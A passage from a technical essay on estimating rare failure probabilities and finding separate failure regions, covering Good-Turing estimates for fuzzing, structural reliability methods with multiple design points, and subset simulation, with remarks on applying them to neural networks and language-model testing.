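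Even if no test has failed, this figure limits the chance of failure on the next input, because a failure would also be something new, but the limit is loose. After 125 million independent tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4 in 100 million, about 30 times lower. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful once testers have found some failures and want to know how likely they are to find other kinds.

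A related formula estimates how many kinds are still missing. If f₁ kinds have appeared once and f₂ have appeared twice, the estimate is about f₁²/(2f₂). After a day, Böhme's fuzzer had seen 95 paths once and 42 twice, which suggests that about 107 were missing. Böhme reports that the fuzzer had found an estimated 97.7% of all paths by then, which implies about 4,560 paths. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, about 830 more.

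### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

Such a shortfall is unsurprising, because these estimates assume that every kind keeps the same probability throughout testing. Fuzzers like the one Böhme used change these probabilities by design. When an input reveals something new, the fuzzer keeps it and tests variations of it, so related behaviours become more likely to appear. Estimates based on the early tests therefore understate how much the later ones will find.

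Böhme's first experiments suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well despite this. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in such campaigns, so a tester who relies on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. The paper introduces new estimators that account for the changing probabilities.

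The estimate can also be too high if one test reveals several kinds at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely used branch. When the 100th test enters this branch, about 1,000 pieces of code run for the first time. This raises the number of pieces seen exactly once to 1,021, so the estimated probability becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They correct this by counting the tests that run at least one such piece, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's.

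The same correction matters for a language model, because one answer can be false, insulting and dangerous at once. If the 12 unique kinds of failure in the earlier example had all appeared in three answers, the estimate would fall from 1.2% to 0.3%.

The estimate also covers only inputs that the testing process can generate, and it is valid only if the same input always produces the same kind of behaviour. For programs that behave randomly, Böhme treats the source of randomness as part of the input.

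### What carries over to learned models

Bishop's explanation does not directly apply to learned models, because their failures need not come from one faulty function. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, and retraining it to fix one failure can change its answers elsewhere. An image network with a continuous score function offers a weaker guarantee. If an input scores strictly beyond the failure threshold, every input within some distance of it also fails. That distance may be too small to matter, so it still needs to be measured. Text has no equivalent guarantee because it is discrete.

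The mapping methods depend on having few inputs. Bishop needed 15 slices to cover every pair of inputs, but covering every pair of values in a CIFAR-10 image would take 4.7 million. Search for Boundary with diagonals would need about 10⁹²⁵ directions. Adaptive random testing also loses its effect if it measures distance between raw pixel values. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the distances between random points typically differ by only about 1%, so the farthest of ten candidates is hardly farther than the others.

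Searching for the boundary along a single line still works, since the number of tests does not depend on the dimension. The search shows how far the failure extends in that direction. Paiton and colleagues measured many such distances for image networks. For a language model, the tester would have to sample several answers at each step, because one safe answer given by chance could send the search the wrong way.

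Bishop's warning about slowly changing inputs probably applies to models that process video or hold long conversations, because each frame or message resembles the one before it.

The Good-Turing estimate transfers best to models, because it uses no distances and does not depend on the number of dimensions. To apply it, a tester can draw prompts at random from a fixed input distribution, sample one answer to each and sort the failures by type. Red teams that build on each successful attack change the distribution as they go, as adaptive fuzzers do, so the estimate needs a separate random sample.

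The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are harmful. If the tester treats every harmful answer as its own kind, the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of failure is 4%, the same as the overall failure rate. If all 40 count as one kind, the estimate is zero. An estimate of 1.2% therefore means little unless the tester also reports the sorting rule, which should preferably be chosen before seeing the answers.

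## Calculating the separate failure regions of engineered structures

Structural engineers use a mathematical model to calculate how likely a structure is to fail, because they can't load thousands of copies of a bridge until some collapse. The model takes a few uncertain quantities, such as the wind load and the strength of the steel, and returns a score that drops below zero when the structure fails. When there are few inputs and the score varies smoothly, engineers can search for the most probable combination of inputs that causes failure, then for others, and list the regions of input values where failures concentrate.

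### The first-order reliability method

Barranco-Cicilia, Castro-Prates de Lima and Sudati-Sagrilo describe the standard calculation in *Structural Reliability Analysis of Limit State Functions With Multiple Design Points* (2009). It has four steps:

1. Convert the inputs to independent standard normal variables. If an input is independent of the others and falls below x with probability F(x), the new value is u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)). A load that only 1% of loads exceed becomes 2.33, whatever its unit.
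2. Find the failing point closest to the origin. The normal density falls with distance from the origin, so this is also the most probable failing point. Engineers call it the design point.
3. Measure its distance from the origin, b, known as the reliability index.
4. Replace the failure boundary with a flat surface that touches it at the design point. The failure probability is then approximately Φ(−b).

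The last step applies the half-space formula from earlier with a noise scale of 1, so an index of 3 gives a failure probability of 0.13%. For inputs that vary continuously, the conversion in step 1 changes distances but does not join separate regions or split connected ones.

Engineers usually find the design point by following the gradient of the score. At each step, the algorithm approximates the score as linear and moves to the point nearest the origin where that approximation equals zero. If the score at the current point u is g and its gradient is ∇g, the next point is ∇g(∇g·u − g)/‖∇g‖².

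A flat surface is often accurate enough when there are few inputs, because most failures then lie near the design point. If b is 3, the density half a unit farther out is only a fifth of its value at the design point, so the boundary's exact position there matters little.

The second-order reliability method also takes the boundary's curvature into account. With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 main curvatures at the design point, κ₁ to κₙ₋₁, which are positive where it bends away from the origin. The simplest version of the estimate is

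Φ(−b) / √((1 + bκ₁)(1 + bκ₂) … (1 + bκₙ₋₁)).

A boundary that bends away from the origin leaves less room for failures than a flat one, so the estimate goes down.

### A failure set with two regions

A small example in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) shows what happens when a calculation misses a failure region. The example has two standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂, and failure means that their product exceeds 6. The failures form two regions, one where both inputs are positive and one where both are negative. These regions are separate because any path between them crosses a point where one input is zero, which makes the product zero.

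The design points are (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6), so b is √12, or about 3.46, for both. The curvature κ at each point is 1/b, so bκ is 1 and the second-order method divides each first-order estimate by √2.

The exact answer comes from a known formula. The product of two independent standard normal variables has density K₀(|z|)/π at the value z, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. Integrating this from 6 upwards gives a failure probability of 3.70 in 10,000. (Breitung prints K₀(6)/π, which is 3.96 in 10,000, but that is the density at 6 rather than the probability of exceeding it.)

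| Estimate | Failures per 10,000 inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, one design point | 2.66 | −28% |
| First-order, both design points | 5.32 | +44% |
| Second-order, one design point | 1.88 | −49% |
| Second-order, both design points | 3.76 | +2% |
| Exact | 3.70 | |

With one design point, the first-order estimate leaves out one failure region and overstates the other by 44%. It is closer to the truth than the estimate with two design points only because these errors partly cancel. An engineer who knew of only one region and corrected for its curvature would make the total less accurate, because the correction would remove the overstatement that partly offset the missing region.

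### Searching for further design points

A gradient search stops at one design point and gives no sign that others exist. Der Kiureghian and Dakessian (1998), in *Multiple design points in first and second-order reliability*, proposed a way to continue. After finding a design point uᵢ*, the engineer adds a penalty to the score around it and searches again:

new score = G(u) + B₁(u) + … + Bₘ(u), where Bᵢ(u) = sᵢ(rᵢ² − ‖u − uᵢ*‖²)².

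Here G is the original score and m is the number of design points found so far. Each penalty raises the score only within a distance rᵢ of its design point, and sᵢ sets the penalty's height. The known design point then no longer counts as a failure, so the search has to move elsewhere. The penalty falls smoothly to zero at distance rᵢ, so the search can still follow a gradient.

In *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, Trần and Staat (2014) applied this to a frame whose horizontal load, vertical load and material strength were uncertain. They set each penalty's radius to 0.4 times the reliability index of its design point.

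| Search | Distance from the origin | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.083 | The frame collapses sideways |
| 2 | 3.240 | The frame collapses sideways and the beam gives way |
| 3 | 3.461 | The beam gives way |
| 4 | 3.307 | A false design point created by the first penalty |
| 5 | 4.070 | A false design point created by the second and third penalties |

The fourth result lay 1.218 from the first design point, just inside the penalty's radius of 1.233, so the search had settled at the foot of the penalty. Trần and Staat stopped there because, they say, experience shows that this happens only when no genuine design points remain.

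The final step is to calculate the probability that an input falls in at least one of the half-spaces. For the frame, the first-order probabilities are 0.102%, 0.060% and 0.027%, which add up to 0.189%. But the half-spaces overlap, because a large load can cause more than one kind of collapse. The overlap of each pair depends on the two reliability indices and the angle between the directions to the two design points. After allowing for the overlaps, Trần and Staat put the total between 0.140% and 0.143%. In the example with the product of two inputs, the half-spaces face in opposite directions and don't overlap, so the total is the sum of their probabilities.

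These narrow limits account only for the overlap between the half-spaces found, not for curvature or missing design points. OpenTURNS's *MultiFORM*, the manual page for a free software version of the method, warns that the search can fail and that the list of design points may be incomplete. The stopping rule is based on experience rather than proof, and a wide penalty can hide a genuine design point close to a known one. Breitung quotes an earlier researcher, Rackwitz, who thought the hardest part is usually knowing whether there is more than one design point.

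Some structures have several failure regions that matter. *Reliability of uncertain dynamical systems with multiple design points* (1999) reports this for structures with a tuned mass damper, a device that reduces vibration.

### Several design points in one region

A single failure region can have more than one design point. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues studied a case with two standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, where failure means that x₂ exceeds 5 − 0.5(x₁ − 0.1)². The boundary is an arch with its top at a height of 5, and everything above and outside the arch fails. This connected region has one design point on each side of the arch, at distances of 2.91 and 3.09 from the origin.

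The exact failure probability is 0.300%. Using only the nearer design point gives 0.183%, an error of 39%. Using only the other gives an error of 67%, and using both reduces the error to 6%. The failure set is still a single region, because the two sides join above the arch.

Hardly any inputs fall where the two sides join. Every path between them passes over the top of the arch, where the density is at most about 1/4,000 of its value at the nearer design point. This is a milder case of the two discs joined by a thread, described earlier. Treating the two sides separately makes sense for estimating risk, even though they are connected.

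The frame's three design points also belong to one region, because all three kinds of collapse occur at once if both loads are large enough.

### Learned substitutes for the score

Running a detailed structural model can take a long time, so engineers often train a faster substitute to predict the score. A common choice is Kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth surface through the scores already calculated. For each new input, it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

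Gouda, Battisti and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment*, combined such a substitute with clustering to find several failure regions. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. Run the real model on a small set of spread-out inputs and fit the substitute.
2. Choose the input that promises the most information, run the real model on it and refit the substitute. Repeat until little remains to be gained.
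3. Use the substitute to move many samples towards failure through a series of stricter thresholds. At each threshold, sort the samples into clusters and draw new ones around every cluster.
4. Run the real model on selected inputs from the final samples, improve the substitute again, and stop when the estimated relative error is below 5%.

To choose inputs for a threshold t, they calculate (t − μ)Φ((t − μ)/σ) + σφ((t − μ)/σ), where φ is the standard normal density. This is the average amount by which the score would fall below t, counting zero when it stays above. It is high for inputs that probably fail and for inputs where the substitute's prediction is very uncertain. Without the uncertain inputs, the search would keep returning to the first region it found.

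The clustering step uses k-means, which divides the samples into k groups so that samples are as close as possible to their group centres. The method chooses k with the Akaike information criterion, a statistical rule that rewards a good fit but penalises extra groups.

In a test with two separate failure regions, the method needed on average about 27 runs of the real model, compared with 120,000 for plain sampling. It estimated the failure probability at 0.352%, while plain sampling gave 0.335%. In a test that engineers usually describe as having four failure regions, it needed about 40 runs and had an error of 2.3%. Both tests had only two inputs.

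The clusters show where failures concentrate, and their number may differ from the number of connected regions. In the test with two regions, the score formula gives three design points, all at a distance of 3 from the origin, and two of them lie in the same region. In the usual version of the four-region test, the four parts meet at corners about 6.5 from the origin, so strictly speaking they form a single ring.

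A substitute can also miss regions because it was trained on too few examples. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions of a test function. The method had found all four after 45 runs because it kept exploring, but an engineer who stopped early would not have known that any were missing.

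The problem gets worse with more inputs. The substitute model in *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) gave an estimated failure probability of zero until it had 65 training samples in a problem with 10 inputs, and 245 in one with 30.

A surrogate model that is accurate on average can still misjudge failures, because they make up a tiny part of the input space. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes a surrogate that was accurate overall but had a 49.5% error when the failure probability was 0.1%. Adding a second surrogate, trained on the area around the failures, reduced the error to 0.9%. This method works only where the engineer already suspects failures.

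### Finding the boundary from passes and failures alone

Gradient searches and smooth substitutes for a model tend to break down when the model returns only a pass or a failure, or a score that jumps unpredictably. Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces*, developed a method that needs no score.

The algorithm connects the tested inputs into a mesh of triangles, or the equivalent shapes in more dimensions. If all the corners of a triangle pass, it provisionally labels the interior safe. If all the corners fail, it labels the interior a failure. If some pass and others fail, the boundary between safety and failure must run through the triangle. Everything outside the mesh counts as unexplored. The algorithm calculates the probability that an input falls in each category, then chooses the next test to resolve as much of the undecided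 probability as possible, either by dividing a mixed triangle or by extending the mesh.

This shows the engineer how much probability lies in mixed and unexplored areas, which is part of the remaining uncertainty. But the method still misses an isolated failure inside a triangle whose corners all pass. The chance of this depends on the size of the triangles, and no pass/fail method can rule it out without further assumptions.

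Gerasimov and Vořechovský recommend the method for at most eight inputs. A mesh that covers a whole box of inputs has to include every corner of the box, and the number of corners grows from 256 with eight inputs to more than a billion with 30.

### An exhaustive search for small neural networks

For some neural networks, we can prove that a search has found every design point. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) assume normally distributed inputs and a network with ReLU units. Such a network is linear once we know which units output zero, so an optimisation program can search through all the combinations and return the most probable failing input.

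The algorithm then draws a flat surface through that point, perpendicular to the line joining it to the centre of the rescaled distribution, and excludes everything beyond the surface. It searches the remaining inputs for the next most probable failure and repeats these steps until no failing inputs remain. Unlike the penalty method, it guarantees that every failure lies beyond at least one of the surfaces.

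In a test with two inputs and two separate failure regions, the algorithm found two points, one in each region. Bai and colleagues then applied the algorithm to a network that classifies telescope images, each summarised by ten numbers. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units and was 87% accurate. They added normally distributed noise to one correctly classified input and searched for all the ways the noise could change the answer. The search returned 217 points for the network and 53 for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

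The network may not have 217 failure regions, because the algorithm can return more points than there are regions, or fewer. If everything outside a polygon around the centre fails, the failures form one region, but the algorithm needs a separate point for each side of the polygon. It can also return too few points, because a small region behind another one may lie beyond the same flat surface and never get its own point. The guarantee is still valuable for estimating the failure probability, since it rules out a region in a direction that nobody has searched.

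The optimisation problem grows in proportion to the number of units, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster. This restricts the exact method to networks far smaller than a modern language model. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) avoids this limit by training a small network to imitate the failure set of a larger system and searching the small network instead. The completeness guarantee then covers only those failures of the larger system that the small network includes.

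### What AI models often lack

These methods need a known input distribution, a smooth score and few dimensions. Engineers can estimate how loads and strengths vary from measurements, but nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph or a prompt. Without one, researchers can't convert the inputs to standard normal variables or identify the most probable failure.

Even a small error in the distribution can move the design point. In another of Breitung's examples, failure means that 1.5x₁² + x₂² exceeds 52. If both inputs are standard normal, the nearest failures lie along the x₁ axis, and the first-order estimate is about four in a billion. Breitung then spreads out the values of x₂ above 3.5, which occur about once in 4,300 inputs. The design point moves to the x₂ axis, and the estimate rises to about two in a million. He doubts that engineers' own probabilities are right, and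 suggests that studying the structure of the failure set may be more useful than calculating its probability.

The score is also a problem for language models, because prompts are discrete and a search could follow random variation in the sampled answers as if it were a slope.

In many dimensions, even a slight curvature of the failure boundary can greatly change the failure probability. Suppose the boundary for an input with 3,072 values is a paraboloid that lies 3 from the origin and bends away from it with a curvature of 0.001 in each of the other 3,071 directions. The boundary is almost flat in any one of those directions. The first-order method estimates a failure probability of 1,300 in a million and the simple second-order method estimates 14 in a million, but the true probability is about 3 in a million. Typical inputs lie about 55 from the origin, so their distance from the boundary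 depends on the slight curvature in thousands of directions, which the first-order method ignores.

Testers can sometimes avoid these problems by varying a few meaningful quantities instead of the raw inputs. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes each test of a four-legged robot by three numbers for the robot's movement, and uses a Gaussian process to search for varied failures. It also covers a planner for self-driving cars. Testers of a language model could similarly vary the length, politeness and technical detail of a request, although some prompts within a region found this way might still pass.

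## Rare-event simulation and the failure regions it can miss

Engineers can list design points only when a model has few inputs and a smooth score. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, testers usually use random sampling instead. To estimate a failure probability of one in a million, plain sampling needs 100 million draws, but importance sampling and splitting can need only tens of thousands. They also produce many failing inputs, which testers can examine for signs of separate regions. However, both methods can miss a region without warning, even one that contains nearly all of the failure probability.

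### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a new distribution in which failures are common. Each failure x counts as f(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where f and q are the densities of the original and new distributions, and each pass counts as 0. The average over all draws estimates the failure probability under the original distribution.

Suppose the input is a single standard normal number and the model fails when it is above 4, which happens with a probability of 3.17 in 100,000. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead of 0, half the draws fail. About 450 draws are then enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

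If the model also fails below −4, the true failure probability doubles, but the tester's 450 draws almost certainly all lie far above −4. The estimate and its apparent error therefore stay the same, and the tester cannot tell from the results that half of the failure probability is missing.

The method also becomes harder to use as the number of input values grows. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to an image with 3,072 pixel values, and we make the noise 10% stronger to produce more failures. The weights then vary so much that, by the usual measure of effective sample size, about 2.5 × 10²⁰ weighted draws are equivalent to one ordinary draw.

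### Splitting, step by step

Splitting doesn't require the tester to know where the failures are, but it does need a score that shows which inputs are closer to failing. The tester chooses a series of ever stricter thresholds, the last of which is failure itself. If F₁, F₂, …, F are the sets of inputs beyond each threshold, every set lies inside the one before it, so

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | the set before it).

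Each factor is the chance that an input already beyond one threshold is also beyond the next. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, describe the usual version, in which the samples themselves determine the thresholds:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set the threshold so that the 10% of inputs closest to failing lie beyond it.
3. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are N samples again.
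4. Move each copy at random without letting it fall back behind the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure, then count the share of samples that fail.

The table shows how this works for one standard normal input when the model fails above 4.26.

| Stage | Threshold | Share of current samples beyond it | Probability of an input beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
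| 2 | 2.33 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

With 1,000 samples per stage, about 100 lie beyond each threshold. Each stage only has to estimate a share of about 10%, and the product of the five shares is about 1 in 100,000.

Step 4 moves the samples because identical copies add no information. Each move starts with a small random change to the input. If the changed input falls short of the current threshold, the sample stays where it was. Otherwise it moves with probability f(new)/f(old), or with certainty if the new input is more probable. Under this rule, samples that already follow the right distribution move from any input A to any input B as often as from B to A, so the distribution stays the same while the copies drift apart. A sequence of these moves is a Markov chain, because each move depends only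 on the sample's current position.

Bect and colleagues give an approximate formula for the relative error, √(T(1 − p)/(Np)), where T is the number of stages, N is the number of samples per stage, and p is the share of samples that survives each stage. For the five stages above, 4,500 samples per stage give an error of 10%. If each copy moves once, the total is 20,700 runs of the model, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. For a probability of one in a million, they calculate 29,700 runs instead of 100 million. These figures assume that one move makes the copies practically independent, but many problems need more moves.

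Breitung repeated one calculation 500 times and found that the probability estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normally distributed. He therefore recommends calculating confidence intervals for the logarithm of the probability.

### What the surviving samples show about shape

When splitting works well, the failures among its final samples are close to a random sample of the failure set, with each failure appearing in proportion to its original probability. This gives testers failures to plot even when they are so rare that plain sampling would produce none.

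Testers can then sort these failures into clusters, each a candidate region. If 700 of 1,000 failures fall in one cluster, that cluster accounts for about 70% of the failure probability. Testers can also measure the failure rate around each failure and average the results. This average describes a typical failure, unlike the rate around a failure found by attack.

As with clusters in structural models, a cluster isn't necessarily a separate region. The shares are also less precise than the same number of independent samples would make them, since many samples can descend from the same few survivors. If only two samples near one region passed an early threshold, hundreds of later samples there depend on those two.

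The samples also contain no information about regions that none of them reached. The simulation can reach a region only if some samples lie near it at every threshold. If 100 independent samples pass a threshold and a region's surroundings hold at least 3% of the probability beyond it, the rule of three puts the chance that at least one sample lies in those surroundings at 95% or more. The simulation may never reach an isolated failure if the score is flat around it.

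### Breitung's counterexample

Breitung designed an example in which splitting usually misses the most important failures. The model has two standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and fails if x₁ exceeds 4 or x₂ exceeds 5. The first condition has a probability of 3.17 in 100,000 and the second only 2.87 in 10 million, so the region where x₁ exceeds 4 accounts for 99% of the failure probability.

The score is the smaller of two numbers, and the model fails when it reaches zero:

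| Part of the failure set | Score near the centre | Score farther out |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand, x₁ above 4 | 0.85 − 0.1x₁, up to x₁ = 3.5 | 4 − x₁ |
| Upper, x₂ above 5 | 2.3 − x₂, up to x₂ = 2 | 0.5 − 0.1x₂ |

The number for the upper part falls quickly at first and then slowly, while the number for the right-hand part does the opposite. After the first threshold, samples moving toward the upper part therefore look much closer to failure than those moving toward the right-hand part, although few inputs reach the upper part.

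The two parts technically form one region, because they overlap where both inputs are large. But the overlap has a probability of about nine in a trillion, so samples are very unlikely to move between the parts.

The table below, calculated from the score formula, shows how the probability beyond each threshold is divided between them when 20% of samples are kept at each stage.

| Probability beyond the threshold | Share in the right-hand direction | Expected number among 200 survivors |
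|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 149 |
| 4% | 2.3% | 5 |
| 0.8% | 1.1% | 2 |
| 0.16% | 4.6% | 9 |
| 0.032% | 19% | 37 |
| 0.0064% | 71% | 142 |
| 0.0032% (failure) | 99% | |

At the third threshold, about two of the 200 survivors are in the part that accounts for 99% of the failures. If the run loses them, it continues towards the upper part and gives an estimate of about 3 in 10 million, a hundredth of the true failure probability.

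Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated the calculation 10,000 times with 1,000 samples per stage. The average estimate was 3.21 in 100,000, almost exactly right. But individual runs were typically off by a factor of 36, as measured by the root-mean-square error of the estimate's logarithm.

One would expect an error of that size if slightly more than half the runs missed the right-hand part. If the survivors were independent, only about one run in ten would lose it at the third threshold, so the dependence between copies makes the problem much worse. The average is still right because the runs that keep the right-hand part usually overestimate its probability.

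Kinnear and DiazDelaO found the same pattern in *Branching Subset Simulation* (2022), using 500 samples per stage and keeping 10% of them. Of 100 runs, 77 missed the area around the most probable failure. The average estimate was 2.4 in 100,000, so the other 23 runs averaged about 10 in 100,000, three times the true value. If 23% of runs reach that area, a tester would need 12 independent runs for a 95% chance that at least one does.

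The score causes this error, not the shape of the failure set. If the score were the smaller of 4 − x₁ and 5 − x₂, the same inputs would fail, but the right-hand part would hold most of the probability beyond every threshold. Breitung makes the same point with two other scores that share a failure set. He reports that the second score leads to an estimate a hundred times too low, although the formula as printed slopes towards the more probable failures and should work.

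### A correct probability with missing regions

Splitting can also estimate the failure probability well while missing some of the regions. In another of Breitung's examples, the model fails if the product of two standard normal inputs is above 15 or below −15, which gives four equally probable failure regions. Of 50 runs, nine found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region.

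Breitung worried that this would cause systematic underestimates. Kanjilal and Bect's results, for a limit of 12 instead of 15, don't support that concern. With 1,000 samples per stage, ordinary splitting gave an average estimate of 1.44 in a million, and the true value is about 1.33 in a million. The four regions are mirror images, so the share of samples beyond each new threshold is the same in all of them, and samples from one region can stand in for those lost from another.

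So a tester who checked only the probability would have no reason to suspect that regions were missing. If the clusters found in one run are truly separate, their number is only a lower limit on the number of regions.

### A separate threshold for each direction

Kanjilal and Bect propose directional subset simulation, which compares samples only with others that lie in a similar direction from the centre of the input space. The tester divides the space into wedge-shaped bins that spread out from the centre. At each stage, the algorithm sets a separate threshold in each bin that keeps about 20% of the bin's samples. It stops exploring a bin once its threshold reaches the failure level, then adds up the bins' estimated failure probabilities. It can also stop early when the remaining bins could add at most 0.1% to the total.

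They tested three ways to divide Breitung's example into two equal bins, again with 10,000 runs and 1,000 samples per stage.

| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Typical error factor of one run | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary splitting | 3.21 | 36 | 8,428 |
| Bins on either side of a diagonal | 3.39 | 2.1 | 9,562 |
| Lower and upper halves | 3.47 | 2.5 | 7,473 |
| Left and right halves | 3.41 | 38 | 10,025 |

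Dividing the space along the diagonal separates the two parts of the failure set, so each gets its own threshold. Dividing it into lower and upper halves cuts the right-hand part in two. Nothing in the lower half competes with the lower piece, so a run that misses the rest of the failure set still finds about half of the failure probability. Dividing it into left and right halves puts the entire right-hand part in the same bin as half of the upper part, so the original problem remains.

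Adding samples helps less than choosing good bins. With 4,000 samples per stage, ordinary splitting was still typically wrong by a factor of 5.1 and needed about 29,000 runs of the model. The diagonal bins had a smaller error with 1,000 samples per stage and a third as many runs.

In the example with four regions, the method found every region when it used four bins, but its estimate of the total was slightly worse. The typical error factor rose from 1.9 to 2.1, and to 2.3 with eight bins, because each bin had fewer samples to set its threshold. Kanjilal and Bect consider this loss of accuracy acceptable when a tester needs to know how much each region contributes.

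The bins are hard to choose in advance. Engineers may know roughly how a structure can fail, but testers often don't know this about a neural network. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is one bin for each combination of input signs, which requires 1,024 bins for just ten inputs.

### Dividing the space during the search

Branching subset simulation uses its samples to decide where to divide the space. At each stage, Kinnear and DiazDelaO select some of the samples and test the midpoint between every pair. They link the pair if the midpoint is at least as close to failing as whichever of the two samples is farther from failing. They then group samples that have many links with each other, and train a simple classifier to draw flat boundaries between the groups. The simulation continues separately in each part, which may divide again, and the final estimate is the sum of the estimates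 from all parts.

At an early stage in Breitung's example, this separates the samples heading right from those heading up. With the same amount of computation, branching gave more accurate estimates than ordinary splitting in every setting tested, although the advantage was smaller when Kinnear and DiazDelaO added 48 irrelevant inputs. Those inputs don't affect the midpoint tests, but they make it harder for the classifier to place the boundaries.

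Testing every pair also limits how many samples the method can use, because 10 samples need 45 midpoint tests and 45 samples need 990. With few samples, a small failure region may contain none of them.

A more recent method, presented in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026), searches for new failure regions before estimating any probabilities. Each search is a small splitting run that follows a single sample at a time. The algorithm records where each search ended and uses the midpoint test to keep later searches away from those areas. If it struggles to find a new starting point, it adds increasingly strong noise. It then runs Markov chains from the failures it found, fits a distribution with one component for each, and uses it for importance sampling.

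Over 100 repetitions on Breitung's example, the estimates varied by only about 7% and needed 1,440 model runs on average. The team then replaced each of the two inputs with a scaled sum of 150 inputs, which raised the total to 300 without changing the failure probability. The estimates then varied by 11% and needed 24,400 model runs. In both versions, the average estimate was about 4% too low, which is more than chance would explain but small compared with the error from missing the right-hand part.

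Another test, of two masses on springs, had two truly disconnected failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. Failure meant that the first mass moved too far. The new method reached both regions in every run. In a version with 100 inputs, a rival method that gradually adapts its sampling distribution estimated the failure probability at 0.79 in 100,000 on average, instead of 2.48. Its 100 estimates varied by only 6%, so close agreement between repeated runs does not show that they have found every region.

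The midpoint test can wrongly split one region or merge separate ones. If a region is curved, the midpoint between two of its points may lie outside it, and the algorithm then treats the region as two. The midpoint between points in two separate regions may also lie in a third, and the algorithm then groups the first two together. In a test on large losses in a financial portfolio, the search often wrongly split one complicated region into several.

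To correct for such duplicates, Kinnear and DiazDelaO calculate an effective number of regions from the fitted components. Two components count as two if they are equally probable and don't overlap, but as one if they overlap completely. A component with little probability adds little to the number, so the number measures how many regions matter for the total risk rather than how many exist. The two parts of Breitung's example would count as about 1.05.

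The standard settings stop the search after about ten starting failures. If the number of important regions exceeds that, the method will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability. The team suggests repeating the calculation with a higher limit if the effective number comes close to the current limit. When there are very many regions, as with the 10,000 dots described earlier, modelling each of them may take more computation than plain sampling.

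### Splitting for image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to neural networks. For an image classifier, they sampled altered copies of one image uniformly, changing each pixel value by no more than a fixed amount. They scored each copy by the margin between the original label and the closest competing label.

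The first test used a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had formulated 500 properties for it and proved that 172 could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations for all of those 172 properties and only those. Plain sampling missed eight of them even with 10 billion draws, so by the rule of three, the chance of drawing a violation was probably below 3 in 10 billion for each of the eight.

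A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for 10 billion plain draws. Common violations would have needed far fewer plain draws, so the comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage in those cases. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample at each threshold, which takes 10 million runs of the network per threshold. With 10 million runs, plain sampling can estimate a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10%, so splitting with these settings saves computation mainly for rarer failures.

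They then tested two small networks on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a larger network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100. As they reduced the allowed change, the failure probability fell smoothly. Wherever failures were common enough to compare, the estimates agreed with plain sampling, which used up to 5 billion draws for the small networks and 5 million for the large one. CIFAR-10 images have four times as many values as MNIST images, and the samples needed more moves to reach similar accuracy for CIFAR-10.

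These checks are good evidence that splitting did not miss most of the failure probability in the cases where comparison was possible. They would not detect a missing region that held 1% of that probability, and they cannot confirm the much smaller failure probabilities that only splitting could estimate. For the large network, memory limits allowed only 300 samples, so about 30 survived each threshold. By the rule of three, splitting could easily lose a region if the area around it held less than 10% of the probability at any stage.

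The score for an image classifier has the same structure as Breitung's. Each wrong label has its own margin, and the label closest to winning determines the score. If the margin for one label improves quickly near the original image and then levels off, it could draw samples away from a label that causes more failures. A tester could guard against this by running splitting separately for each wrong label, much as directional subset simulation does for each direction. This would not help if one label had several failure regions.

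### When splitting finds no failures

If a model has no failures, the thresholds keep approaching failure without reaching it, and ordinary splitting never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped it when the estimated probability fell below a chosen limit and reported a probability of zero. In their last experiment the limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁰⁹.

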